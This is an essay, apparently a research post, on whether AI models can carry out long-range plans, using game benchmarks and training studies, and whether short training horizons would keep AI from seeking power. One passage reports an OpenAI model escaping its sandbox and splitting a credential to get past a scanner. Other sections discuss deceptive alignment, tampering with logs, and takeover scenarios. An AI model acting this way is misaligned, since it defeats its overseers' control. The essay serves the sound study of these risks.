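| Opus 4.5 | Spent over 50,000 steps in one office building because it ignored a key lying on the floor, then 112,000 steps in a mansion where it could not work out which switches opened which barriers |
| Opus 4.6 | Reached the last cave in about 30,000 steps, then spent months there because it did not recognise the floor switches that it had to push boulders onto |
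| Opus 4.7 | Recognised the switches, solved the puzzles and finished the game |

Notes helped the models use information from much earlier in the game. Opus 4.5 walked past an item long before it needed it, then used its notes to return quickly when it needed the item. Opus 4.6 seems to have lost a useful note, however. One viewer recalled that it had written down what the floor switches looked like, which helped with later puzzles, and then deleted the note while tidying its files.

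#### What the scaffolding contributed

Before Opus 4.7 played, the developer added tools for zooming in on the screen and storing screenshots, and let the model press more buttons per step. The zoom tool does not seem to have been decisive. Opus 4.7 could see the switches without it, so that part of the improvement probably came from the model. But the longer button sequences saved many steps, and nobody reported testing the older models with the new tools, so it is unclear how far they would have got.

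The developer of the Gemini Pokémon runs gradually removed a map, ready-made helpers for finding routes and solving boulder puzzles, and data on which squares were walkable. A Gemini model finished Pokémon Blue without these tools in early 2026, so they were no longer necessary, although the model could write its own programs to find routes.

Models also differ in how well they use the same kind of memory. The blogger qingze relays an example from Anthropic in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased on the Fable 5*. The scaffolding provided files for notes, and the model decided what to keep in them. After 14,000 steps, an early Claude model had 31 disorganised files and was still in the second town. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had won three badges and had ten files arranged in folders, including a list of lessons from its own failures.

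#### What the models had already read

Anthropic says that a later model, Claude Fable 5, finished Pokémon FireRed from screenshots alone. According to the blogger qingze, the company gave no step count, cost or number of attempts. To test the claim, qingze built simple scaffolding that gave the model a screenshot and its own notes at each turn. Every 20 turns, the model replaced the older history with a summary. It won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40, and the run ended at turn 2,000.

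Fable 5's written reasoning shows that it relied on its memory of Pokémon games, despite instructions not to. At turn 78, it predicted which creature its rival would choose and that a battle would follow. About 141 turns before the game gave it a particular errand, it noted which town to visit and what to collect there. The model prepared for events well ahead, which is a kind of foresight, but this foresight came from text about the game.

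The blogger thinks finishing the game at this pace is a question of budget. The evidence does not establish this, because earlier Claude models got stuck well after the first badge.

Finishing Pokémon is also limited evidence of long-range strategy. The game blocks progress until the player completes certain tasks, and walkthroughs list those tasks in order. Claude mostly failed at immediate puzzles, for which it had little or no memorised solution. The game allowed tens of thousands of steps, so a model could finish by persisting, without making many sacrifices for a later advantage.

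Speed is a harder test. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) measured the game time models took to reach the first badge in Pokémon Blue. Claude Opus 5 took 160,021 frames, or about 45 minutes, while the human record is about 11 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol took 283,474 frames, Grok 4.6 took 477,140, and Kimi K3 got stuck near the start. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (2025), a competition with more than 100 teams, also found considerable gaps between general language models, specialised reinforcement learning agents and the best human players.

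### Plans that the models did not carry out in Civilization

Civilization VI gives a player more reason to make early sacrifices for later gains. Players found cities, develop technology and compete with rival civilisations over more than 300 turns, and can win in six ways. A city that produces settlers must delay soldiers or buildings, but the cities those settlers found add to the player's output for the rest of the game.

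*CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) had four models play 23 complete games against built-in opponents. Each game involved thousands of actions and took two to eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 won two of eight games, Gemini 3.1 Pro won one of six, GPT-5.4 lost all eight and Kimi K2.5 lost its only game. These samples are too small to rank the models. All three wins came from scientific development, which requires sustained research followed by space projects late in the game.

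The scaffolding provided 76 tools for reading the game state and giving orders, as well as a diary and a playbook of more than 200 lines. The playbook explained why early cities matter and recommended four or five by turn 100. Claude and GPT averaged 4.7 cities at that point. They may have been following the playbook rather than making a long-range investment of their own, and there is no controlled comparison without it. Before Andrews and colleagues introduced the final scaffolding, only 4 of 19 trial games reached a natural end.

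However, the models did not follow the playbook consistently. They were supposed to check every 20 turns how close each rival was to winning, but they did so only every 30 to 75 turns. In 8 of the 20 games they lost, they did not check in the last 20 turns, although a check would have revealed the threat. A human player sees much of this information on the screen, while the models had to request it. Andrews and colleagues do not claim that more checks would have prevented the defeats.

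They also compared the plans in the diaries with what the models did next. They examined 142 commitments, such as founding a second city, and gave half credit for those that a model had partly carried out. The models scored 58 per cent after ten turns and 63 per cent after 20. After 20 turns, they had done nothing about 27.5 per cent of the commitments. Some of these may have been sensible changes of plan, which the measure cannot distinguish from neglect. The models were also following an instruction in the playbook when they wrote plans. Still, the written plans did not reliably predict what a model would do within the next 20 turns of a 300-turn game.

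### Errors that accumulate during long tasks

A model can fail at a long task because it has a bad plan or because it makes mistakes while carrying out a good one. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated the second problem by giving models the plan and the knowledge they needed. Each model received a list that matched words with numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, it had to look up a given word and add its number to a running total.

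If a model completes each step correctly with probability p, never corrects a mistake and makes its errors independently, it can complete

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps with probability s. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 per cent, it has an even chance of completing 693. A gain of less than one percentage point therefore makes the possible task ten times as long.

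The models did worse than this formula suggests. Nearly all of them handled the first step almost perfectly when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made an error by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues made a chosen share of the models' earlier answers wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Larger models were more accurate after a long history of correct answers, but their accuracy still fell when the history contained errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

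Notes in the scaffolding can similarly carry forward errors that a model might otherwise forget. In one of the blogger qingze's early Pokémon runs, a small model wrote that it could not move in any direction. It relied on this note over what the screen showed for more than 1,800 turns, until qingze ended the run.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words from the list a model could add up in a single answer with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding numbers is much simpler than playing a game, and a model does not have to add them one after another. These results show that models can execute one simple kind of long task, but not that they can plan equally far ahead.

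In a stricter test, each step depended on the last. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b calculate MD5 hashes, short fingerprints of a text. The model had to use simple tools 196 times in the right order and carry four large numbers from step to step. A single mistake would make the result wrong. The model was correct in 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer, or 62 per cent. Another 71 runs produced no answer, although some were development runs that the researchers stopped. If all 71 count as failures, the success rate is 20 per cent, still above the 14 per cent expected if each step were 99 per cent accurate.

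The scaffolding affected performance here too. When Pai and Xian removed the model's earlier reasoning from the text it received at each step, its success rate fell sharply. Moving the same reasoning into its visible replies did not help. The same model could therefore complete almost 200 dependent steps or fail early, depending on how the surrounding software handled its reasoning.

#### Whether newer models have solved the problem

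The step counts from 2025 are now out of date, but newer models still do worse as tasks get longer. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) found that when tasks in a physical setting were lengthened, the success rates of two older models fell, from 96 to 4 per cent for Claude 4 Sonnet and from 93 to 7 per cent for GPT-5-mini.

Two benchmarks from October 2026 show that the problem persists in current models. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol completed 32 of 77 long computer tasks. GPT-6 Astra did better overall, mainly because of its lead on software reconstruction tasks. It also repeated itself less. In the first 40 steps of these longer tasks, 28 per cent of its commands repeated an earlier one, compared with 50 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* nevertheless concludes that carrying out long tasks remains a central bottleneck.

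*ExeWorldBench* (2026) asked models to write code for 3D scenes in which one event sets off the next. In one set of tasks, scores for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 (the latter running in Anthropic's Claude Code) fell to about a fifth of their initial level when the chain reached 13 steps. GPT-6 Astra's scores fell much less when it ran in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding software, so better scaffolding can reduce the decline even for one of the newest models.

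### Training on short chains

These tests used finished models whose training tasks outsiders cannot inspect. Motwani and colleagues instead controlled the length of the training tasks by linking simple school maths problems into chains, so that each answer supplied a number for the next problem. For example, a babysitter's earnings determined the price of a wallet in the following question. The model, Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, earned a reward only if the final answer was correct.

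Some copies trained only on single problems, and others only on chains of five. The rest started with single problems and then trained on chains that grew by one problem at each stage. The table shows the percentage of chains that each copy solved.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 4 problems | 5 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
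| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Curriculum up to three | 84.9 | 56.2 | 37.8 | 15.6 | 8.6 |
| Curriculum up to five | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

Training on single problems barely helped with longer chains. The original model solved 82.8 per cent of single problems, so it would have solved about 69 per cent of two-problem chains if its errors had been independent. It solved only 35 per cent. Motwani and colleagues infer that solving long chains requires skills that a model cannot learn from single problems, such as keeping track of intermediate results.

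The curriculum improved performance on chains longer than those used in training. The copy trained on chains of up to three problems more than doubled the original model's success on chains of four and five. The benefit faded quickly as chains grew longer, and the copy trained on chains of up to five solved only 2.2 per cent of eight-problem chains, though the original model solved none.

Starting with the longest chains failed because the model rarely earned a reward. A model with a 50 per cent chance of solving each problem completes a chain of ten about once in 1,000 attempts. In a simplified mathematical model, Motwani and colleagues show that the number of attempts needed for a useful update grows exponentially with the length of the chain, and that a curriculum reduces this to linear growth. The Generals.io agent also benefited from a curriculum, in which its developers first placed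 the two generals close together.

The curriculum also improved results on problems that the researchers had not chained together. On a 2024 competition for strong school mathematicians, accuracy rose from 5.1 to 10.5 per cent, while training on ordinary single problems raised it to 6.9 per cent. The experiment used a small model and training chains of at most five problems, so it supports only a modest extension beyond the length the model was trained on, far short of the thousands of decisions in a game of Civilization.

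## Whether short training horizons would keep an AI from seeking power over the long run

Developers can give a model thousands of attempts at a maths problem or a match, but not at a ten-year project. Some researchers think this will limit the danger from AI. They expect a system trained on tasks that last hours or weeks to have no reason to spend years gaining power over people, and no particular talent for it.

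Training on short tasks might keep an AI from seeking power over the long run in two ways. The AI might not learn how to carry out a long strategy, or it might not care what happens after its task ends. Either would make a long campaign for power unlikely, but ability and goals are separate, and an AI could lack one and still have the other. Games mostly provide evidence about ability.

### Ability and goals

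The usual reason to expect an AI system to seek power is that power helps with almost any aim. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (Ngo, 2022; later revised with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". A machine that only has to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off only until the coffee arrives, while a machine with an aim for the next century has a reason to gather resources for much longer.

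The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether AI systems might perform well in training in order to gain power later. In a 2025 essay, he lists what a system would need before it sought power on a large scale. It must be able to make plans, stick to them and consider plans that involve seizing power. It must care about outcomes far enough in the future that it has time to gain power and use it. It must also prefer seizing power to its best alternative, given the risk of failure and anything it dislikes about the methods. A model with ten minutes to finish a coding task may recognize that breaking into other computers would help, but it has no time to benefit. Carlsmith thinks many useful tasks are too short to make large-scale power-seeking worthwhile, though helping a company grow over five years may be long enough.

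A system can produce long-range plans without having long-range goals. Carlsmith imagines a model that cares only about the reward for its next piece of advice. Its user wants to make a billion dollars, legally and ethically, by the end of next year. If the user can recognise good next steps but could not have thought of them, the model earns the most reward by suggesting steps that lead to the billion. This works only if the user can't be fooled and the model can't seize control of the reward. OpenAI Five's developers did something similar when they rewarded the system for destroying towers and earning gold, which they knew lead to victory.

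A system can also have a distant objective and be bad at reaching it. The language models that played Civilization VI were instructed to win a game of more than 300 turns, but they neglected many of their own plans. Because their objective came from those instructions, the length of their training tasks did not limit how distant that objective could be. Carlsmith suggests that developers may increasingly give agents long-term objectives through instructions, because training a model on year-long attempts to raise a company's profit would take too long.

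### Why planning further ahead might bring little advantage

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued for a limit in a 2022 essay. They call a goal long-term only if it requires planning on the scale of taking over the world, over long periods and with many people involved. Winning a game of chess, designing a bridge and choosing stocks for next week are all short-term by this definition. Every strategy in the games above is also short-term, so superhuman play in Dota 2 or Stratego does not contradict their argument.

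Barak and Edelman accept that someone may build a powerful AI with long-term goals, but they doubt that it would defeat people helped by powerful short-term AI systems. They compare two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. They argue that people would lose control only if systems with long-term goals dominated, which would be like the second firm winning decisively.

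Barak and Edelman's main reason for doubt is that the distant future is hard to predict, however intelligent the forecaster. Complex weather models beat simple ones over a few days, but the advantage fades in longer forecasts. They expect the same in business and politics. They also cite Swedish army entrance tests, in which men who became engineers, lawyers or doctors tended to score higher than those who became chief executives or politicians.

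The test scores are weak evidence. If leaders also need luck or charisma, the average score among successful leaders can be modest even though intelligence helps them all. The scores also cover only the human range of intelligence. The argument from unpredictability is better, but it applies less to power than to detailed plans. Someone who can't predict the economy in 2040 can still expect money and allies to be useful then, and uncertainty makes flexible resources more attractive.

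Several readers of the essay also objected that an AI with no advantage in long-range planning could rely on its short-range skills, such as breaking into computer networks. OpenAI Five lends this some support because it may have won many games through its skill in fights. Chess also gives a reason to doubt that people with AI assistants will stay ahead. Barak and Edelman themselves note that teams of humans and chess engines used to beat engines alone, but that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the humans no longer helped.

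#### Learning from a distant reward

Barak and Edelman also argue that distant rewards give an AI too little to learn from. If any step can lead to a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward falls exponentially with the length of the task, as it did with long chains of maths problems. They therefore expect developers to train powerful systems on short tasks.

Barak and Edelman argue that an AI trained on short tasks would reliably develop a long-term goal only if that goal were connected to the short-term reward. They imagine an AI programmer that earns a reward whenever its code passes a set of tests. In use, it also writes the tests for its future work. If it cared about its total reward, it might write a faulty test now, accept a low reward for it and pass easily later. They do not expect this, because training rewarded each task separately. In a footnote, they concede that short tasks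 might still produce long-term goals by accident, but think preventing this would be easier than giving a long-term system the right goals.

The example depends on the training keeping tasks separate, and Krueger and colleagues showed that an outer loop of selection can undo that separation. Developers may also find ways to train on longer tasks. Barak wrote on his blog, Windows on Theory, in March 2026 that AI capabilities were still improving exponentially, citing a graph by the research organisation METR that tracks the length of tasks models can complete. The 2022 essay's claim was about the advantage over people with AI assistance, so longer tasks do not refute it, but they do mean that "short-term" systems can do more.

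### "A week at most"

Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety and alignment of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, bases a similar argument on the length of training. In a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, which appeared in June 2026, he predicted that developers would not train on year-long attempts, but "maybe" on attempts of "a week or a month at most", according to the transcript published by 80,000 Hours. Wiblin wrote in his summary of the interview that developers run reinforcement learning "over a week at most". That wording has been attributed to Shah, but the upper limit he gave was about four times as long.

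Shah was responding to arguments by Carlsmith and by Ajeya Cotra. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, on the blog Cold Takes, Cotra argues that training ever more powerful models with human feedback on many kinds of tasks would probably lead to an AI takeover if companies raced ahead. One way this could happen is that inaccurate feedback accidentally rewards deception.

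Shah agreed that this could easily happen, but he expected such a system to exploit opportunities for a high score within the week or month that its training covered. Taking over the world would require goals with a much longer horizon. He thought that deception learned on short tasks might generalise to long ones and knew of no argument that ruled it out, but he did not consider it the default outcome. He still considers the danger plausible enough to justify a lot of work on preventing it.

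A system can run longer than its training tasks lasted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes models that may act on their own for "hours, days, or even weeks". OpenAI does not say how long the training episodes were, so the post neither confirms nor contradicts Shah's prediction.

The post does describe what one such model did during limited use inside the company:

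- In a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's Slack. The contest's own instructions said to submit them on the public website GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the software that was supposed to isolate it, then made the public submission.
- On another task, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions. When a scanner blocked an access credential, the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and put them back together while the program ran. It openly said that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

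Earlier models had usually stopped at such barriers. This one persisted and could combine steps that each looked harmless. In both cases it was trying to complete its task, which is roughly what one would expect from Shah's argument. Neither case suggests an aim that would outlast the task. But the model did gain access that OpenAI had tried to deny it, so a system can seek power on a small scale without having long-range goals.

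OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them specifically to remember helped. Short training horizons can therefore also create a safety problem if a model's persistence carries over to longer runs better than its attention to restrictions.

### The incentivized episode

Carlsmith makes the argument about goals more precise. He defines the "incentivized episode" as the period after an action over which training directly punishes a system for ignoring the action's consequences. If training ran from 1 January to 1 July 2023, this period could be much shorter than six months but not longer, because nothing that happened after training could have influenced an update.

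The incentivized episode need not match what developers call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. Carlsmith gives the example of an agent that, each day, can take a reward of 1 for itself or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. Whether training favours generosity depends on the algorithm, not on whether developers call each day an episode, as Krueger and colleagues found in a similar game. Similarly, developers train language models to predict one token at a time, but because of the network's structure, training also reinforces computation that helps with later tokens.

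The incentivized episode can be long even when each update covers only a short stretch of play, because a value function like OpenAI Five's can make each update reflect much later consequences.

Training doesn't directly pressure a system to care about anything beyond the incentivized episode. A system that gives up reward within the episode for a benefit after it ends will score worse, and training will push it to stop. Carlsmith points out that this holds whether the episode lasts five minutes or a year. Neither length gives a system a direct reason to care about distant galaxies in five trillion years.

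#### Goals that training neither rewards nor removes

Training that doesn't push a system towards a longer-term goal won't necessarily remove one. Carlsmith imagines training a system to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. It might learn the goal of collecting coins within those ten minutes, or of collecting coins over all time. The two goals produce different behaviour only if the system can use part of the ten minutes to get more coins afterwards. If it can't, both goals earn the same reward, and training may produce either one.

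The goal it learns could depend on which of the two is easier for the network to represent. "Collect coins" might be simpler than "collect coins until the ten minutes are over". Carlsmith also compares training with evolution, which has run for only a few billion years and so could not have selected people for their effects a trillion years ahead, yet some people try to influence the very distant future. The analogy shows that a selection process can produce goals that extend past the period it selected over, but not how often machine learning would do so.

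Carlsmith thinks that longer episodes make such goals somewhat more likely. A system trained on month-long tasks would have more practice at predicting distant consequences and might have more of the mental habits that a long-range schemer needs. He admits that part of this is a hazy intuition. With month-long episodes, even a system that cared only about reward within the episode would have a reason to support any attempt to seize control of its rewards that could succeed within the month. The difference between "a week" and "a month" in Shah's remark therefore matters for safety.

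Developers may also create longer-term goals on purpose. A company that wants profit three years from now can reward a model today for decisions that seem likely to produce it. The model may learn to impress its judges, or it may come to care about the profit itself. Carlsmith worries that judging decisions before their results are known does not distinguish similar goals very well. For example, a manager might correctly predict that a decision will make money but miss the harm it will do to others. Even training a model to be harmless encourages it to consider the distant future, because developers want it to refuse to help with a bomb that will not go off for ten years.

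### Overseers who lengthen the horizon

In a reply to Barak and Edelman, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether training horizons would stay short. If a company rewarded an AI that writes code for what happened in the first hour after the code went into use, including how fast it ran and what users said, the AI would have an incentive to write good code, but also to hide faults, alter logs or fake user reports. The company could judge the code by reading it instead, but would then lose useful information about how well it works.

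Weeks later, the company notices the tampering because customers have left. It labels those cases as failures and trains on them. The system may learn not to tamper, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that people would later discover. In the second case, the system has a reason to influence what people find out weeks afterwards. The company has therefore trained a system with a longer horizon, although it only wanted code that worked in the first hour.

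Selection could have the same effect even without training on those examples. If 95 per cent of systems tampered whenever that brought a quick reward, and the other 5 per cent behaved well because they had long-term goals, a company that discarded every system it caught would keep the 5 per cent. Christiano's "wild guess" was a 40 per cent chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same methods.

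One objection was that companies would deal with the cause, because hidden faults cost them money, as false accounting does. The reply was that a quick fix may remove every visible symptom, and a company under competitive pressure will then stop looking for the cause. Defenders of short horizons also pointed out that companies already turn distant aims into nearer ones. Company leaders may want profit in ten years, but they ask engineers for a faster website, which they can measure now.

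OpenAI's response to its 2026 incidents is a partial test. The company built new evaluations from the incidents, worked to reduce the model's unwanted actions and began monitoring whole runs. Improvements on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in use, and OpenAI saw no serious circumvention in the first several weeks after it restored access. This is encouraging, but OpenAI could also see none for a while if the model had learned what the monitor detects.

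### Goals that generalise to a larger scale

Ngo and his co-authors expect advanced systems to learn "broadly-scoped" goals, which apply over longer periods, at larger scales or in more situations than their training covered. They give the example of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that was trained to follow instructions in English and learned to follow them in French as well. A later system might carry out instructions that take much longer than any in its training. They also compare AI systems with people, who grow up seeking the approval of those around them and sometimes later seek it from millions of strangers or from future generations.

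These examples don't show that goals extend through time in the same way. Following instructions in French extends a behaviour to another language, not to a later date. Ngo and his co-authors also cite models that solved longer problems than they had trained on, but a model can learn to add longer numbers without having goals about anything that happens after it answers. The comparison with people is closer, although people's lives include many long projects with real consequences.

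Their argument about resources is stronger. Many tasks require money, information or access, so training may reward a system for acquiring them in one task after another. The system could come to value resources for their own sake, even if each task was short. In OpenAI Five's training, gold was useful only until the match ended, but money and access to computers often remain useful after a task is over.

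A system that already had a long-range goal might also protect it during training. Suppose two systems share the same unwanted goal, but only one looks far ahead. The short-sighted one acts on the goal immediately, and training changes it. The far-sighted one behaves well because it understands that this will leave its goal intact and make people more likely to deploy the system. Ngo and his co-authors call this deceptive alignment. Training on short tasks could then favour long-range goals, even though the reward never measured distant results. Christiano made the same point in his reply, but thought it was an open empirical question whether training would produce such systems or ones that simply wanted a high score.

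The mechanism requires a system that understands its own training and already has a long-range goal. Barak and Edelman's side of the debate focused on where that goal would come from. Carlsmith's coin example and the argument about resources offer possible answers, but neither gives a probability.

### How an attempt at power differs from a match

Long-range strategy is in several ways easier to learn in games than in an attempt to take control from people. OpenAI Five could practise in an enormous number of matches, and the basic rules stayed the same. Its opponents were usually about as strong as it was, so it both won and lost often. Its developers also knew which early achievements lead to victory.

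No AI system has a record of earlier takeovers to learn from, and bootstrapping has no result to carry back if no attempt has ever reached the end. The Generals.io agent could start with easier games, in which the two generals were close together. A system that wanted to seize power could practise parts of the task, such as gaining access to a computer, but it would have no easier worlds in which to practise the whole takeover.

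An agent that loses a match starts another, but people might shut down or retrain a system that tried to gain power and failed. Having only one attempt would also create a difficulty for the people in charge. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, Shah says that a system might behave well until it was strong enough to succeed, so safety methods would have to keep working beyond the point at which anyone could safely test them.

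However, a takeover could happen without a single long plan. *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, also by Carlsmith, includes the possibility that many AI systems separately seek power over a long period and together leave people without control, without ever coordinating. Each system could be pursuing a fairly near-term goal. Short horizons would offer less protection against this than against one system with a plan spanning decades.

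General-purpose models also start with knowledge that OpenAI Five lacked. OpenAI Five began with random parameters and had to learn through play that territory was useful. A language model's training data describes how companies, politicians and criminals gained influence and why many of them failed, so the model doesn't need thousands of trials to learn that money and allies are useful. AlphaStar also benefited greatly from human knowledge. A general model trained on short tasks may therefore be able to plan further ahead than the OpenAI Five results suggest.

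But written knowledge helps most with familiar situations. Claude played much of Pokémon competently, then spent months stuck on puzzles about which it seems to have memorised little that helped. An AI system trying to take control from people who were watching for such an attempt would face many situations that no one had described in advance.

### The premises that games can test

The games weaken the premise that training on a short reward horizon produces only short-range ability. The main evidence is OpenAI Five's sacrifices, since AlphaStar and the Generals.io agents did not train on short reward horizons. OpenAI Five also earned rewards along the way, so its play supports only the claim that an agent can serve distant outcomes if nearby rewards track them well enough. Whether this applies to seeking power depends on whether ordinary tasks reward gaining money, access and trust in a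 way that tracks long-run control, which none of the games tests.

Evidence from language models gives less support to the idea that training on short tasks builds long-range ability. Motwani and colleagues assume in their mathematical model that training on shorter chains cannot improve the skill specific to a longer one. Their measurements fit this assumption fairly well, even though training on chains of up to three problems also improved results on longer ones. If longer chains begin like shorter ones, the estimated chance that a model solved the fourth problem after solving the first three rose only from about 33 to 41 per cent. The corresponding chance for the fifth problem hardly changed, from 54 to 55 per cent. Most of the improvement on longer chains therefore came from fewer mistakes on the first three problems.

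Games give some support to Barak and Edelman's claim that looking further ahead brings diminishing returns. OpenAI Five's gains shrank as its developers lengthened the horizon, and SearchBot gained nothing from simulating more than three or four turns of Diplomacy. But both agents still beat strong human players, so diminishing returns did not protect people from an opponent with better judgement about the near future.

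The games also give reason to doubt that developers will choose to keep horizons short. OpenAI lengthened OpenAI Five's horizon during training and found that agents with longer horizons won more games. A company has the same incentive to lengthen horizons if training on longer tasks produces a more useful product. Cost and delay may still prevent it from training on tasks that last years, as Shah expects.

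Games provide almost no evidence about the premise about goals. None of the agents pursued anything beyond the end of its match, but none had the opportunity, because each match started from scratch and nothing an agent did could make a later one easier. The reset also meant that training would not have penalised an agent for caring about later matches, since it would have played the current one in the same way. To test the premise, researchers would have to let agents sacrifice part of one match for an advantage in the next, and compare different training methods. Krueger and colleagues ran a small version of this test with a delay of one step, and found that whether agents made the sacrifice depended on training details unrelated to the stated horizon.
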